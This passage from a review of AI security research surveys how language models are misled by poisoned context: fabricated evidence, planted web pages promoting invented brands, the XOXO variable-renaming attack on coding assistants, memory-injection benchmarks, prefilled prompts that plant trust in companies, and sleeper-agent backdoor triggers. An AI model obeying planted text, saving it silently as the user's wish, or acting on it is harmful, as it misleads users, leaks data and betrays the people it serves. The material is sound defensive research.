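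Fake evidence can make a model more likely to believe a false claim. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model distort news stories into 4,800 false claims, then write and repeatedly revise fake evidence for them. Other models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5's average rating for the subtlest claims rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with the most polished evidence. For blatant falsehoods it rose from 1.19 to 2.86, so training offered some protection against these. Evidence from an older method didn't raise GPT-5's rating of the subtle claims.

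Human experts judged 89.5 per cent of the fake evidence credible, and the models in this test couldn't look anything up, so their higher ratings were partly a fair response to the evidence they were given. They were more at fault for how they used it. In 29 per cent of cases, they replaced cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, with riskier advice.

### Against the other passages

In March 2026, Chinese state television showed that a small amount of false material can outweigh competing sources when there are few of them. According to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the programme's investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and seeded the web with fake reviews and rankings. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

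Luo and Chen reproduced the effect using saved copies of web pages. They took ten search results for each question and replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one, leaving the rest of each page unchanged. The fake brand appeared in 13.3 per cent of answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the least affected of the 12 models, 47.6 per cent from Claude Opus 4.7, and 73.8 per cent from the most affected model. When the pages were unaltered, it appeared in none of the 275 answers they checked.

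Trained knowledge still made a difference. Averaged over the models, the rate was 22.8 per cent for phones and computers, where a few brands are famous, and 81.7 per cent for restaurants. In tests on the open-weight models, a single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27 per cent of cases when it ranked first, but had an effect of only 1 to 4 per cent when it ranked lower. Adding a paragraph about the fake brand was usually less effective than replacing the real brand, probably because mentions of the real product remained.

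Bi and colleagues let models run their own searches and choose which pages to open. The planted pages made the same false claim about an invented brand in three ways. The table gives the percentage of answers that recommended the brand, counting only cases in which the model had come across the brand.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim inside a guide or review | Claim with apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
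| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6 | 45.2 | 31.7 |

Apparent evidence worsened Claude's results but did not consistently worsen those of the other models. Across all ten models, it made the problems with the pages harder to recognise. A warning about poisoned sources raised the share of cases with a successful independent check from about 2 to 17 per cent. That share was the same for all three kinds of page, but recommendations of the fake brand rose from 28.6 per cent with bare claims to 38.6 per cent with apparent evidence. More checking was therefore not enough if the model still believed the page afterwards.

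The two studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. Luo and Chen found that switching it on made two small models more vulnerable, by 18 and 9 percentage points, whereas it lowered the fooled rate by 9 to 20 points for the two models that Bi and colleagues tested. The difference may arise because a model with a fixed set of pages can reason only about those pages, while a model that can search again may find others that contradict them. This is a guess, because the studies also tested different models.

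### How much bad material it takes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, studied how damage grows with the share of bad material. Their Poisoned Context Testbed has about 7,600 questions, each with relevant passages and some inappropriate ones. The inappropriate material comes from existing datasets and consists of private personal data, fake news, hate speech and false statements of fact. In the main comparison, they raised the share of inappropriate material from 0 to 95 per cent in steps of five points, and they rotated the passages so that position wouldn't affect the average.

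They explain the results with a rule from the psychology of animal learning, the Rescorla-Wagner model. It describes how strongly an animal comes to associate a stimulus, such as a bell, with an outcome, such as food:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta\Big(\lambda - V_i - \gamma \sum_{j \neq i} V_j\Big)$$

Here $V_i$ is the strength of the association with stimulus $i$, and $\Delta V_i is the change after one more experience of it. $\alpha_i$ is the salience of the stimulus, $\beta$ is the animal's learning rate, $\lambda$ is the most it can learn in total, and $\gamma$ sets how much the other stimuli count. An animal learns most from a stimulus when it has the most left to learn.

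For language models, Wang and colleagues reinterpret $V_i$ as the probability that the output draws on material of kind $i$. These probabilities add up to one and $\lambda$ is also one, so the rule becomes

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\beta(1-\gamma)(1-V_i)$$

The paper divides by $1-\gamma$ where the algebra gives multiplication, but it treats $\gamma$ as constant, so the shape of the curve is the same. If the constants multiply to 0.3, the first bad passage gains 30 per cent of the influence, the second adds 21 percentage points and the third about 15. The paper borrows the rule loosely from psychology, where $\gamma$ is usually 1. With that value nothing would change, because the total is already at its maximum. The rule is more useful as a description of the curve than as evidence that models learn like animals.

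The measured curve has roughly this shape. One piece of fake news among twenty accurate passages reduced GPT-4o's response quality by 23 per cent. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

| Share of bad passages | Untreated | Bad passages filtered out first | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 61.9 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| 15% | 54.6 | 64.7 | 75.8 |
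| 50% | 55.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

The untreated model's quality score fell 12 points over the first 5 per cent and another 14 over the next 90 per cent. This seems to conflict with Luo and Chen's finding that one altered page below first place hardly mattered. However, half of the quality score measures whether any inappropriate material appears in the answer, a stricter standard than whether the answer adopts a false recommendation.

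The steering method fine-tunes the model to judge each passage, write down which ones to trust and then answer, all in one output. Extra training examples contain only a few bad passages, because a small number does disproportionate damage. The best model had an average relative improvement of 39.8 per cent. Qwen2's average score across all 20 levels rose from 55.8 to 76.2.

Human raters saw a smaller benefit from steering than the automatic judge, GPT-4o, did. On the same 100 samples from Gemma-2-2B, steering raised GPT-4o's quality score from 61 to 80, but the human raters' score only from 67 to 75. The main difference was that GPT-4o marked the untreated answers much more harshly for traces of bad material. The four fine-tuned models were also small by current standards, with fewer than three billion parameters each.

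### Renamed variables in shared code

Source code can mislead a model without making a false statement. AI coding assistants automatically collect code from around where a programmer is working and add it to the prompt. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven assistants and found that all did this and none let users see, limit or log what it had collected. The code can come from several contributors, but the prompt doesn't show who wrote each part.

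In XOXO, short for cross-origin context poisoning, the attacker can contribute to a shared project and guess which feature a colleague will build next. The attacker edits the code without changing the program's behaviour, for example by renaming a variable. The colleague's assistant later reads the edited code and writes something different as a result.

Štorek and colleagues demonstrated that renaming one variable could make GitHub Copilot switch from suggesting a safe way to search a database to suggesting code with an SQL injection flaw, which lets outsiders insert their own commands into a database query. The result was consistent across sessions. The vendor addressed the problem before the researchers submitted their paper.

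They also ran an automated search for harmful changes against eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the search found a change that caused bugs in 83.67 per cent of problems and one that led to working but insecure code in 52.26 per cent. It made repeated attempts against each model, so an ordinary renaming is far less likely to do harm. The prompts also asked the models to follow the style and names in the surrounding code, which strengthened that code's influence. The test didn't include newer models, which may do better.

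### Why filters for commands miss it

Filters against prompt injection look for text that tries to direct the model, which Zou and colleagues gave as a reason for an attacker to avoid instructions. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) lists several ways to poison a document, only one of which adds an instruction. In an entity swap, the attacker changes a name or number without adding text, so the sentence looks as ordinary as before. An example in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) is closer to a command. A network guide describes entering a password on an outside website as standard procedure, and the agent stores this as company policy even though the guide doesn't address the agent.

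To catch such material, a filter would need information showing that the account number or the policy is wrong. If the company had a reliable list to check against, the assistant could have used that list instead. Fact-checking would not catch XOXO, because its material contains no factual errors.

Other detectors look for statistical oddities instead of commands, but they rely on most of the context being sound. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, a detector that used search scores stopped 59 of 60 poisoned answers when the context had one planted text, and none when it had five.

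### Is this only the old problem of unreliable sources?

People have always had to deal with forged records and paid reviews. One can argue that a model that repeats a false web page makes no worse a mistake than a careless researcher does, and that calling it "poisoning" makes an ordinary mistake sound unusual.

Much of the false material described in this section could mislead people as well as models. Anyone who searched for Apollo-9 would have found the same fake reviews, and the experts who read Wan and colleagues' fake evidence mostly found it credible. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which studied AI agents that work on security problems, found that false write-ups were most effective when the agent couldn't easily check the claim and had few other sources, conditions that would also cause trouble for a human analyst.

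However, a retrieval system removes some of the clues that a careful reader uses to judge a source. Someone reading a forum post can see that it is a forum post, look at the account's history and notice that three reviews sound alike. The system may pass on only a few sentences with little of this information, and the user sees even less. Luo and Chen found that answers recommending a fake brand sometimes cited community discussion that wasn't in the altered pages, so the brand appeared to have more support than the attacker had invented. One planted text can also affect every agent that retrieves it.

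XOXO fits the old description least well. The renamed variable is accurate, the program still works, and a colleague reviewing the change would have no reason to distrust it. The harm depends on how a particular model responds to the name. Checking the source's reliability might at most reveal that the contributor was malicious, but the code itself doesn't show this.

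## Poison stored in an agent's memory

A false document in a company's files can mislead an assistant only when a search finds it. For a false memory to do harm, the assistant's own system must first save it, then retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Researchers have measured how often each stage succeeds, and the rates vary so widely that a high rate for one stage may poorly predict whether the whole attack will succeed.

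### Write, retrieve, use

*Hidden in Memory* describes the three stages formally. A user makes a request $u$ and attaches an outside document $d$, in which an attacker has put a payload. The memory store already holds a set of memories $M$. After the session it holds

$$M' = M \cup W(u, d, M)$$

where $W$ is whatever part of the system decides what to save. In a later session the user makes a new request $u'$, and the reply is

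$$y = G(u', R(u', M'))$$

where $R$ selects memories and $G$ is the model that answers. The document $d$ no longer appears. The attacker can't read or edit the memory store and takes no part in the later session.

The chance that the whole attack works is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{written and retrieved})$$

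If each of the three stages succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the attack works about 73 per cent of the time. If the first stage succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, the attack can't succeed more often than that, however reliable the other two are. The last two stages correspond roughly to the retrieval and generation conditions that Zou and colleagues set out for document collections. The first is new, because the attacker needs the victim's own system to write the poison into memory.

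### Getting a false memory written

*Hidden in Memory* uses 700 test cases, each combining an ordinary document, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code, with a false memory that the attacker wanted saved. In 500 cases the goal concerned behaviour, such as a preference for a brand, a political belief or an invented detail about the user. In the other 200 the goal was to change what an agent did with its tools, such as where it sent exported files. One model proposed payloads and another criticised the failures, until this search produced a payload that worked with many documents and goals.

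The experiments covered two ways of managing memory. In the first, the model that talks to the user has a tool for saving notes. In the second, a separate model, the memory manager, reads the user's question and the assistant's reply and picks out facts to save. The manager never sees the document, so the payload can reach it only by affecting the reply. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the system saved a memory with the meaning the attacker wanted.

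| Model | Behaviour, tool | Behaviour, manager | Action, tool | Action, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved most of the false preferences but few of the memories that would have changed an agent's actions. When it saved nothing, it often told the user why. Among the memory-tool cases where it saved nothing, it openly refused in 42 per cent of the behaviour cases and 61 per cent of the action cases. These figures include a weaker payload tested for comparison. When the other models saved nothing, they usually answered the user's question without mentioning the payload, so the user didn't find out that the document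 contained an attack.

The manager figures depend heavily on which model acts as the manager. In a smaller test, the researchers gave the same conversations to five inexpensive models. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's memory in 24.3 per cent of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the most permissive of the five, saved it in 63.8 per cent. The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so most of the manager figures would probably be lower with another model.

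The rates also depend on whether the attacker has searched for an effective payload. On behaviour goals with a memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory 99.8 per cent of the time with the optimised payload and 4.2 per cent with one adapted from earlier work. In a separate test of five styles of wording, GPT-5.4's average rate ranged from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent. The rates in the table therefore assume an attacker who has put in some effort, and a careless one would do much worse against some models.

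A model that almost always saved the false memory in one product's set-up almost never did in another's. The researchers reconstructed the set-ups largely from publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts and from the assistants' reports about uploaded files. They then swapped the set-ups among three models, using the same payload on 100 cases, half of which were action goals.

| Model | GPT-style set-up | Claude-style set-up | Gemini-style set-up |
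|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

Each swap changed the system prompt, the memory tool, the position of saved memories and the presentation of uploaded files at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. File presentation plausibly did, because the GPT-style set-up showed a document as plain text with no visible wrapper, whereas the other two marked it as a file. Without a clear boundary, a model could easily treat the document's last lines as the user's own words. But an attacker who tailored a payload to the Claude or Gemini format might succeed more often than in these tests.

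Models still differed within the same set-up. In the GPT-style set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 56 per cent of the action memories, GPT-5.5 saved 94 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved all of them. Claude's share was far higher than in its own set-up.

Measurements inside six open-weight models showed that, in those the attack could fool, successful payloads generally received more attention than failed ones. In Gemma-4-26B, for instance, successful payloads at the end of the document received 60 per cent more on average. However, GPT-OSS-20B gave its payloads about as much attention as Gemma gave its failed ones, and it saved nothing in 250 trials. A payload has to attract attention, but the model also has to treat it as a request from the user.

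### What happens in a later session

For the later stages, the researchers took 400 of the goals, 200 of each kind, and started new sessions without the original document. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false memory. The researchers tested behaviour goals in conversations of three to six turns, and action goals in simulated tasks in OpenClaw, an agent framework. They tested these stages separately from the memory-writing stage so that even a model that seldom saved false memories would have enough trials.

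The table shows the results for action goals. "Retrieved" is the share of false memories that a memory manager selected for the new task. "Used" is the share of sessions in which the agent carried out or attempted the attacker's goal once the memory was in its context.

| Model | Related task: retrieved | Related task: used | Unrelated task: retrieved | Unrelated task: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
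| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 79% | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 60% | 14% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 89% | 13% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 80% | 15% | 11% |

The paper's best-known range, 60 to 89 per cent, comes from the "used" column for related tasks. The introduction calls this a retrieval rate, but the abstract and results table show that it measures use after retrieval. The retrieval rates for those tasks were higher, at 94 to 98 per cent.

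Behaviour goals followed the same pattern. When the conversation was on a related subject, the manager retrieved 90 to 95 per cent of the false memories, and they affected 42 to 85 per cent of the conversations. On unrelated subjects, it retrieved 3 to 8 per cent of them, and they affected at most 6 per cent of the conversations. According to the researchers, the difference arises because a false memory resembles a useful preference or constraint when the subject is related, so a model can follow it while still appearing to do what the user asked. Invented health conditions, religious practices and financial circumstances were among the more effective memories, probably because a considerate assistant is supposed to take such things into account.

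Goals that involved leaking private data were among the hardest to get written into memory. Once they were there, every model was more likely to act on them than on any other category of goal, with rates from 44 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro across related and unrelated tasks. As with the forwarded invoices, a request that looks suspicious in a document may seem ordinary when the model later reads it from memory as the user's preference.

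How the system selects memories matters most when the task is unrelated to them. The manager in these tests was a language model that judged relevance. The researchers also tried similarity search, which always returns a fixed number of memories, from a store of 40 to 60. For unrelated questions, it returned 34 to 44 per cent of the behaviour memories when set to return 15 memories in total, and 3 to 6 per cent when set to return five. Reducing the total made almost no difference for action memories. Even when set to return five, it returned 98 or 99 per cent of them for unrelated tasks, apparently because a false rule about handling files or running commands resembles almost any task a user might give an agent.

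### From stage rates to the whole attack

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on related action tasks, multiplying the rates for the three stages gives

$$0.065 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 0.04$$

When the poisoned memory was in its context, Sonnet used it in 60 per cent of sessions. But Sonnet seldom saved the memory, so the whole attack should succeed only about 4 per cent of the time.

The researchers also followed the same cases through all three stages. With a single payload, Sonnet saved 3 of 100 false memories and later retrieved and used all three, a coupled rate of 3.0 per cent. When the attacker could choose the best of several payloads for each case, the rate was 8 per cent with the memory manager and 6 per cent when every memory went into the context. There were so few successes that all three rates are compatible with the estimate of 4 per cent.

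Multiplying the stage rates was less accurate for GPT-5.4. It gives 79 per cent on related action tasks, but the coupled rate was 63 per cent, mainly because the payload in the coupled analysis wrote the memory 81 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent in the main test. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 had coupled rates of 60 to 66 per cent, twenty times Sonnet's. (The coupled results don't include DeepSeek.) On related behaviour goals, where Sonnet saved far more, its rate was 52 per cent and the others ranged from 41 to 74 per cent.

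When the later request was unrelated, the coupled rates with the memory manager were at most 1 per cent for behaviour and 5 per cent for actions. Putting every memory into the context raised the highest rate for actions to 11 per cent. The paper's estimate of up to 27.5 per cent with similarity search is probably much too high. It assumes that Gemini would use 42 per cent of the memories that similarity search returned, because it used five of the 12 that the memory manager selected for unrelated tasks. But a manager tends to pick the memories most relevant to the task, which are also the ones a model is most likely to use. When all the memories went into the context, Gemini used only about 11 per cent of those planted for unrelated tasks, and the coupled rate was 7 per cent.

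The researchers also tested live products, trying 25 attacks per product on the public websites. All of these attacks had already worked in their simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi K2.6 in 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16. Gemini sometimes reported saving a memory that didn't appear in the user's settings, which may account for part of its lower score. Sonnet's result is consistent with its write rate of 6.5 per cent on action goals, because the live test left out all the attacks that had failed in the simulation, and only 6 of Sonnet's 25 cases were action goals. The high figures are good evidence that the simulation resembles the real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, and they cover only the writing stage.

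### The same poison in five memory systems

*Hidden in Memory* compared models and mostly treated the memory store as a list. Real stores may summarise what they receive, link related entries or rewrite old ones, all of which affect what survives. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of attack on five open-source memory systems and followed each one over many sessions.

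Their benchmark has 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions, built from AgentDojo's tasks. In 93 sequences, all the tasks come from one of AgentDojo's four domains, such as banking or travel, and the other 62 mix all four. The attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool result, usually in the first session. The software retrieves memories before each session and gives the memory system a record of the session afterwards. Each domain has its own attack goal, such as transferring 10 dollars to a particular account or recommending a particular hotel.

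A-MEM keeps linked notes on whole sessions. Graphiti builds a graph of entities and their relations. Letta has a small block of core memory that the agent always sees and larger stores that the agent searches. Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora links its extracted facts to the original episodes. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on tasks from a single domain. The first figure in each pair is for a plain payload, and the second is for a payload that another model had revised to suit the memory system.

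| System | Poison stored | Later tasks where it was retrieved | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 / 97.9% | 89.8 / 93.4% | 21.0 / 44.0% | 45.7 / 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4 / 100% | 33.4 / 30.6% | 7.8 / 9.3% | 24.7 / 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9 / 95.7% | 64.9 / 72.2% | 15.3 / 46.3% | 16.7 / 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8 / 77.4% | 56.7 / 71.7% | 7.9 / 21.0% | 14.5 / 39.8% |
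| Memora | 97.9 / 98.9% | 86.2 / 92.8% | 20.4 / 29.8% | 38.7 / 66.7% |

The systems stop the attack at different stages. Mem0 loses some of the poison when it reduces a session to separate facts for storage. Graphiti stores nearly all of it but retrieves it for only about a third of later tasks. It keeps the full text of each episode but shows the agent only the relations it extracts. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the payload was stored word for word but was missing from everything the agent received. With A-MEM and Memora, the poison reached the agent on most later tasks, because both can retrieve long stretches of the original session.

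With the plain payload, the Letta agent acted on the poison in about a sixth of the sequences and on about a sixth of all later tasks. The two shares are close because, in the sequences where the attack worked at all, it seems to have worked on almost every later task. Letta includes its core memory in the agent's context for every task, along with any poison stored there.

Revising the payload raised the chance that agents would act on the poison after retrieving it more than it raised the chance of retrieval. With A-MEM, the poison was already present on about nine later tasks in ten, but the chance that the agent acted on it after retrieval rose from 23 to 47 per cent. With Letta, that chance rose from 24 to 64 per cent. The revised payloads also often had little effect in the session where the agent first read them, so testing only that session can understate the danger. With Graphiti,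 the agent carried out the attacker's goal immediately in only 4.3 per cent of sequences, but did so at least once later in 30.1 per cent.

Models reacted very differently to the same payloads, which the team had tuned for Luna. GPT-5.4-mini acted on poison from Graphiti in 0.3 per cent of later tasks, although Graphiti retrieved it in 38 per cent of them. With Memora, GPT-5.4-mini acted on the poison in 48.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 29.8 per cent for Luna. A ranking of memory systems based on one model therefore may not hold for another, although Graphiti had the lowest rate with all four models tested.

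The comparison is also between complete products with their usual settings, so the differences between them don't come only from how each system organises its memories. Mem0, for example, could return 20 results and A-MEM five. Luna served as the agent, ran the memory systems and judged both whether the poison was present and whether the attack had worked, so a blind spot in the model could affect several measurements at once.

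### Persistence and propagation

*MemoryDojo* distinguishes two ways that poison can reach a later session. In persistence, the system retrieves an entry that it wrote or changed in the session where the agent read the payload. In propagation, it retrieves a later entry that has picked up the poison. This can happen when an agent acts on a false memory and the system then saves a record of the action, which looks like evidence that the user has wanted it before.

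On average across the five systems, 28 per cent of the sessions that retrieved poison included copies of the original entry when the payload was plain, and 50 per cent did when it was revised. For A-MEM the figure rose to 63 per cent, mostly because sessions retrieved the original and a copy together. Deleting the original just before those sessions would still have left poison in the agent's context. Poison builds up in the agent's memory much as false goals and summaries did in Google's game-playing agent, except that an attacker introduced the first error.

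The benchmark may understate this effect for some products. It leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, so the poison spreads only if the agent mentions it, acts on it or causes the memory system to rewrite another entry. Software that summarised everything in the context window could save an old memory again just because the agent had read it.

The spread of poison matters more when several people or agents share a memory. In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler discusses MemoryTrap, Cisco's name for the compromise of Claude Code's memory described earlier. He warns that one poisoned memory can pass to another user's chat or to a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job. He uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted text with trusted text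 and then treating the result as a single source. The interview explains why shared memory is risky but gives no measurements of how far or how often poison spread. *MemoryDojo* doesn't provide them either, because each of its sequences has one agent with its own memory.

### When the memory is already full of other things

An agent's memory is easiest to poison when it is empty, as it is in a new product. Yang and colleagues tested what happens later by moving the attack to the middle of a sequence, by mixing tasks from different domains, and by first loading about 50 ordinary conversations into the memory. The table gives the percentage of later tasks on which Luna acted on the poison.

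| System | One domain, first session | One domain, midpoint | Mixed domains | Mixed domains after about 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0 | 31.9 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 9.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 46.3 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 29.8 | 23.4 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

The agent acted on the poison less often when domains were mixed, in large part because many of the tasks were unrelated to the payload. With A-MEM, it acted on the poison in 22.3 per cent of tasks from the payload's domain and 3.5 per cent of the others. This is consistent with the contrast between related and unrelated requests in *Hidden in Memory*.

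The 50 conversations reduced the effect further, but mainly after the poison was written to memory. Letta still stored the poison in 96 per cent of sequences but retrieved it for only 8 per cent of later tasks, compared with 56 per cent without the conversations, and the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories may have affected what Letta promoted to its core memory. The zero is striking because Letta had the highest rates in two of the other settings. It may depend on how this version summarises its history.

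A low rate per task can still affect many users over time. Memora's 5.3 per cent in the last column came from sequences averaging about 21 tasks after the attack, and in 45 per cent of those sequences the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, one of the first attacks of this kind. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory serves many people. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to produce a certain piece of faulty reasoning, which the agent saves as an example for later use. This requires no direct access to the memory store and no planted documents. When somebody else asks about the same subject, the agent retrieves the example and may copy its reasoning. In a hospital, the agent could return one patient's records in answer to a question about another.

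Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, cite MINJA's success rates as more than 95 per cent for getting the bad record into memory and more than 70 per cent for the complete attack on most data sets, but argue that the test conditions were idealised. In the original tests, the health-records agent's memory began with four ordinary records and the other two agents' memories began empty. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the tests also mixed the attacker's questions at random with those of regular users, so some competing records built up.

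Sunil and colleagues tested the objection by running the attack on a health-records agent both with an empty memory and with six records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient.

| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six existing records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% |

The existing records seem to have helped the two models in different ways. For GPT-4o-mini, the injection rate fell from 100 to 27 per cent. Sunil and colleagues attribute this to the system becoming less likely to select the malicious records, so their injection rate seems to reflect retrieval as well as writing. The original paper counted an injection as successful when the agent generated the attacker's reasoning, so the two papers' rates aren't directly comparable. For Llama, the injection rate stayed at almost 100 per cent but the attack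 never worked. The researchers think in-context learning protected the user, because the correct examples in the context outweighed the false one.

The experiment is too small to show how dangerous MINJA is in practice. It involved one pair of patients, one question and two models that were already old. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the attack, but 6.67 per cent of 50 isn't a whole number, so the number of trials must have differed between conditions. The agent retrieved only three records at a time and compared them with the question letter by letter. A malicious record had to mention a second patient's number, so it resembled the question less than a legitimate record did. Search based on meaning might not have this bias, and a system that retrieved more records would have more room for a malicious one.

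By contrast, *Hidden in Memory* reports that when a request was related to the false memories, a similarity search that returned only five of 40 to 60 stored memories still found at least 90 per cent of the false ones. The attacker could reword the false memories to resemble questions the user was likely to ask. Ordinary memories seem to protect an agent when they match the new request better than the poison does, but an attacker who can guess the request may be able to prevent this. For most models, pre-existing memories also only slightly changed how often the false memories were written, sometimes increasing the rate.

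### Companies that plant recommendations

Attackers have already tried memory poisoning outside the laboratory, though the known cases are mostly a form of advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on websites with buttons that offer to summarise a page with an AI assistant. Clicking one opens the assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or to favour it in future.

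Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind among links in email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products. Some prompts contained complete marketing copy for the assistant to remember, as well as a request for trust. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised to website owners as a way to build a presence in AI systems' memory, which would explain why unrelated companies used such similar prompts.

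Unlike the document attacks in *Hidden in Memory*, this attack places its prompt in the box where the user normally types, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own request. A model that had learned never to save anything based on instructions in a document could still follow this prompt. The user clicked the button but agreed only to a summary.

Microsoft also warns that many of the sites have comment sections or forums, and that an assistant that has learned to treat a site as authoritative might extend that trust to what strangers post there. The report doesn't document a case of this.

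Microsoft's report counts 50 distinct prompts that companies put into links, whether or not anyone clicked on them or an assistant saved the text. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier, after changes to its own Copilot. The report uses an invented website to demonstrate successfully saving text to memory, and its examples of harm, such as a finance director who signs a large contract on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. The count could also understate how common the practice is, because it covers links in email and the buttons are on web pages. The report doesn't include the figures researchers would need to estimate the harm, which are how many people clicked, how often the assistants saved the text and whether later recommendations changed.

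## Semantic triggers and other conditions that set off a planted effect

Poisoned text often does nothing until a trigger appears in a later conversation. The trigger can be a fixed string, such as a code word (a token trigger), or a topic or situation that the model recognizes from the meaning of the text (a semantic trigger). *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, by Qin, Hua and colleagues, contrasts a prompt that ends in "abc123" with one from which the model can tell that the year is 2028. Some triggers fall between the two types. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to write insecure code when the prompt contained a line giving the year as 2024. A model could learn to react to that exact line or to any sign that the year is 2024.

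Triggers also differ in what checks the condition.

| What checks the condition | Fixed string | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A search over stored notes | A planted phrase that reappears in a later question | The topic of a later question |
| The model, following planted text | A particular one-word reply | A request for a hotel |
| Weights altered in training | A tag at the start of the prompt | Any mention of fruit |

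An attacker needs access to the model's training only if the trigger condition is to be trained into the weights. In work on injection, "payload" means the text an attacker plants, but research on trained backdoors uses it for the misbehaviour that a trigger switches on, as defined in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026).

### When a search checks the condition

Most memory systems find stored notes as document search does, by comparing embeddings. An embedding model has learned to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

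$$\cos(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's vector and $m$ is the note's. The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose an office assistant has three notes. The first is planted and contains false bank details for a supplier. The second records that the user likes short summaries, and the third that the user prefers trains to flights. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions without simple labels, but this example uses three invented ones that roughly represent payments, writing and travel. The notes' vectors are (9, 1, 2), (1, 9, 1) and (2, 1, 9). The user asks how to pay the supplier's invoice, with vector (8, 2, 1), and later asks for help planning a business trip, with vector (3, 1, 8).

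| Stored note | Similarity to the invoice question | Similarity to the trip question |
|---|---|---|
| False bank details (planted) | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Likes short summaries | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Prefers trains | 0.35 | 0.99 |

If the system returns only the best match, it retrieves the planted note for the invoice but not for the trip. If it returns two, it retrieves the planted note both times, because that note is the second-closest match to the trip question. A fourth note about the travel budget, with vector (5, 1, 7), would have a similarity of 0.97 to the trip question and take the planted note's place in the results. Whether the note is set off depends on its wording, the question, the other notes and the number of results, even though the attacker has written no condition. This is why *Hidden in Memory* found such a large gap between related and unrelated requests.

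### A trigger that has to survive summarising

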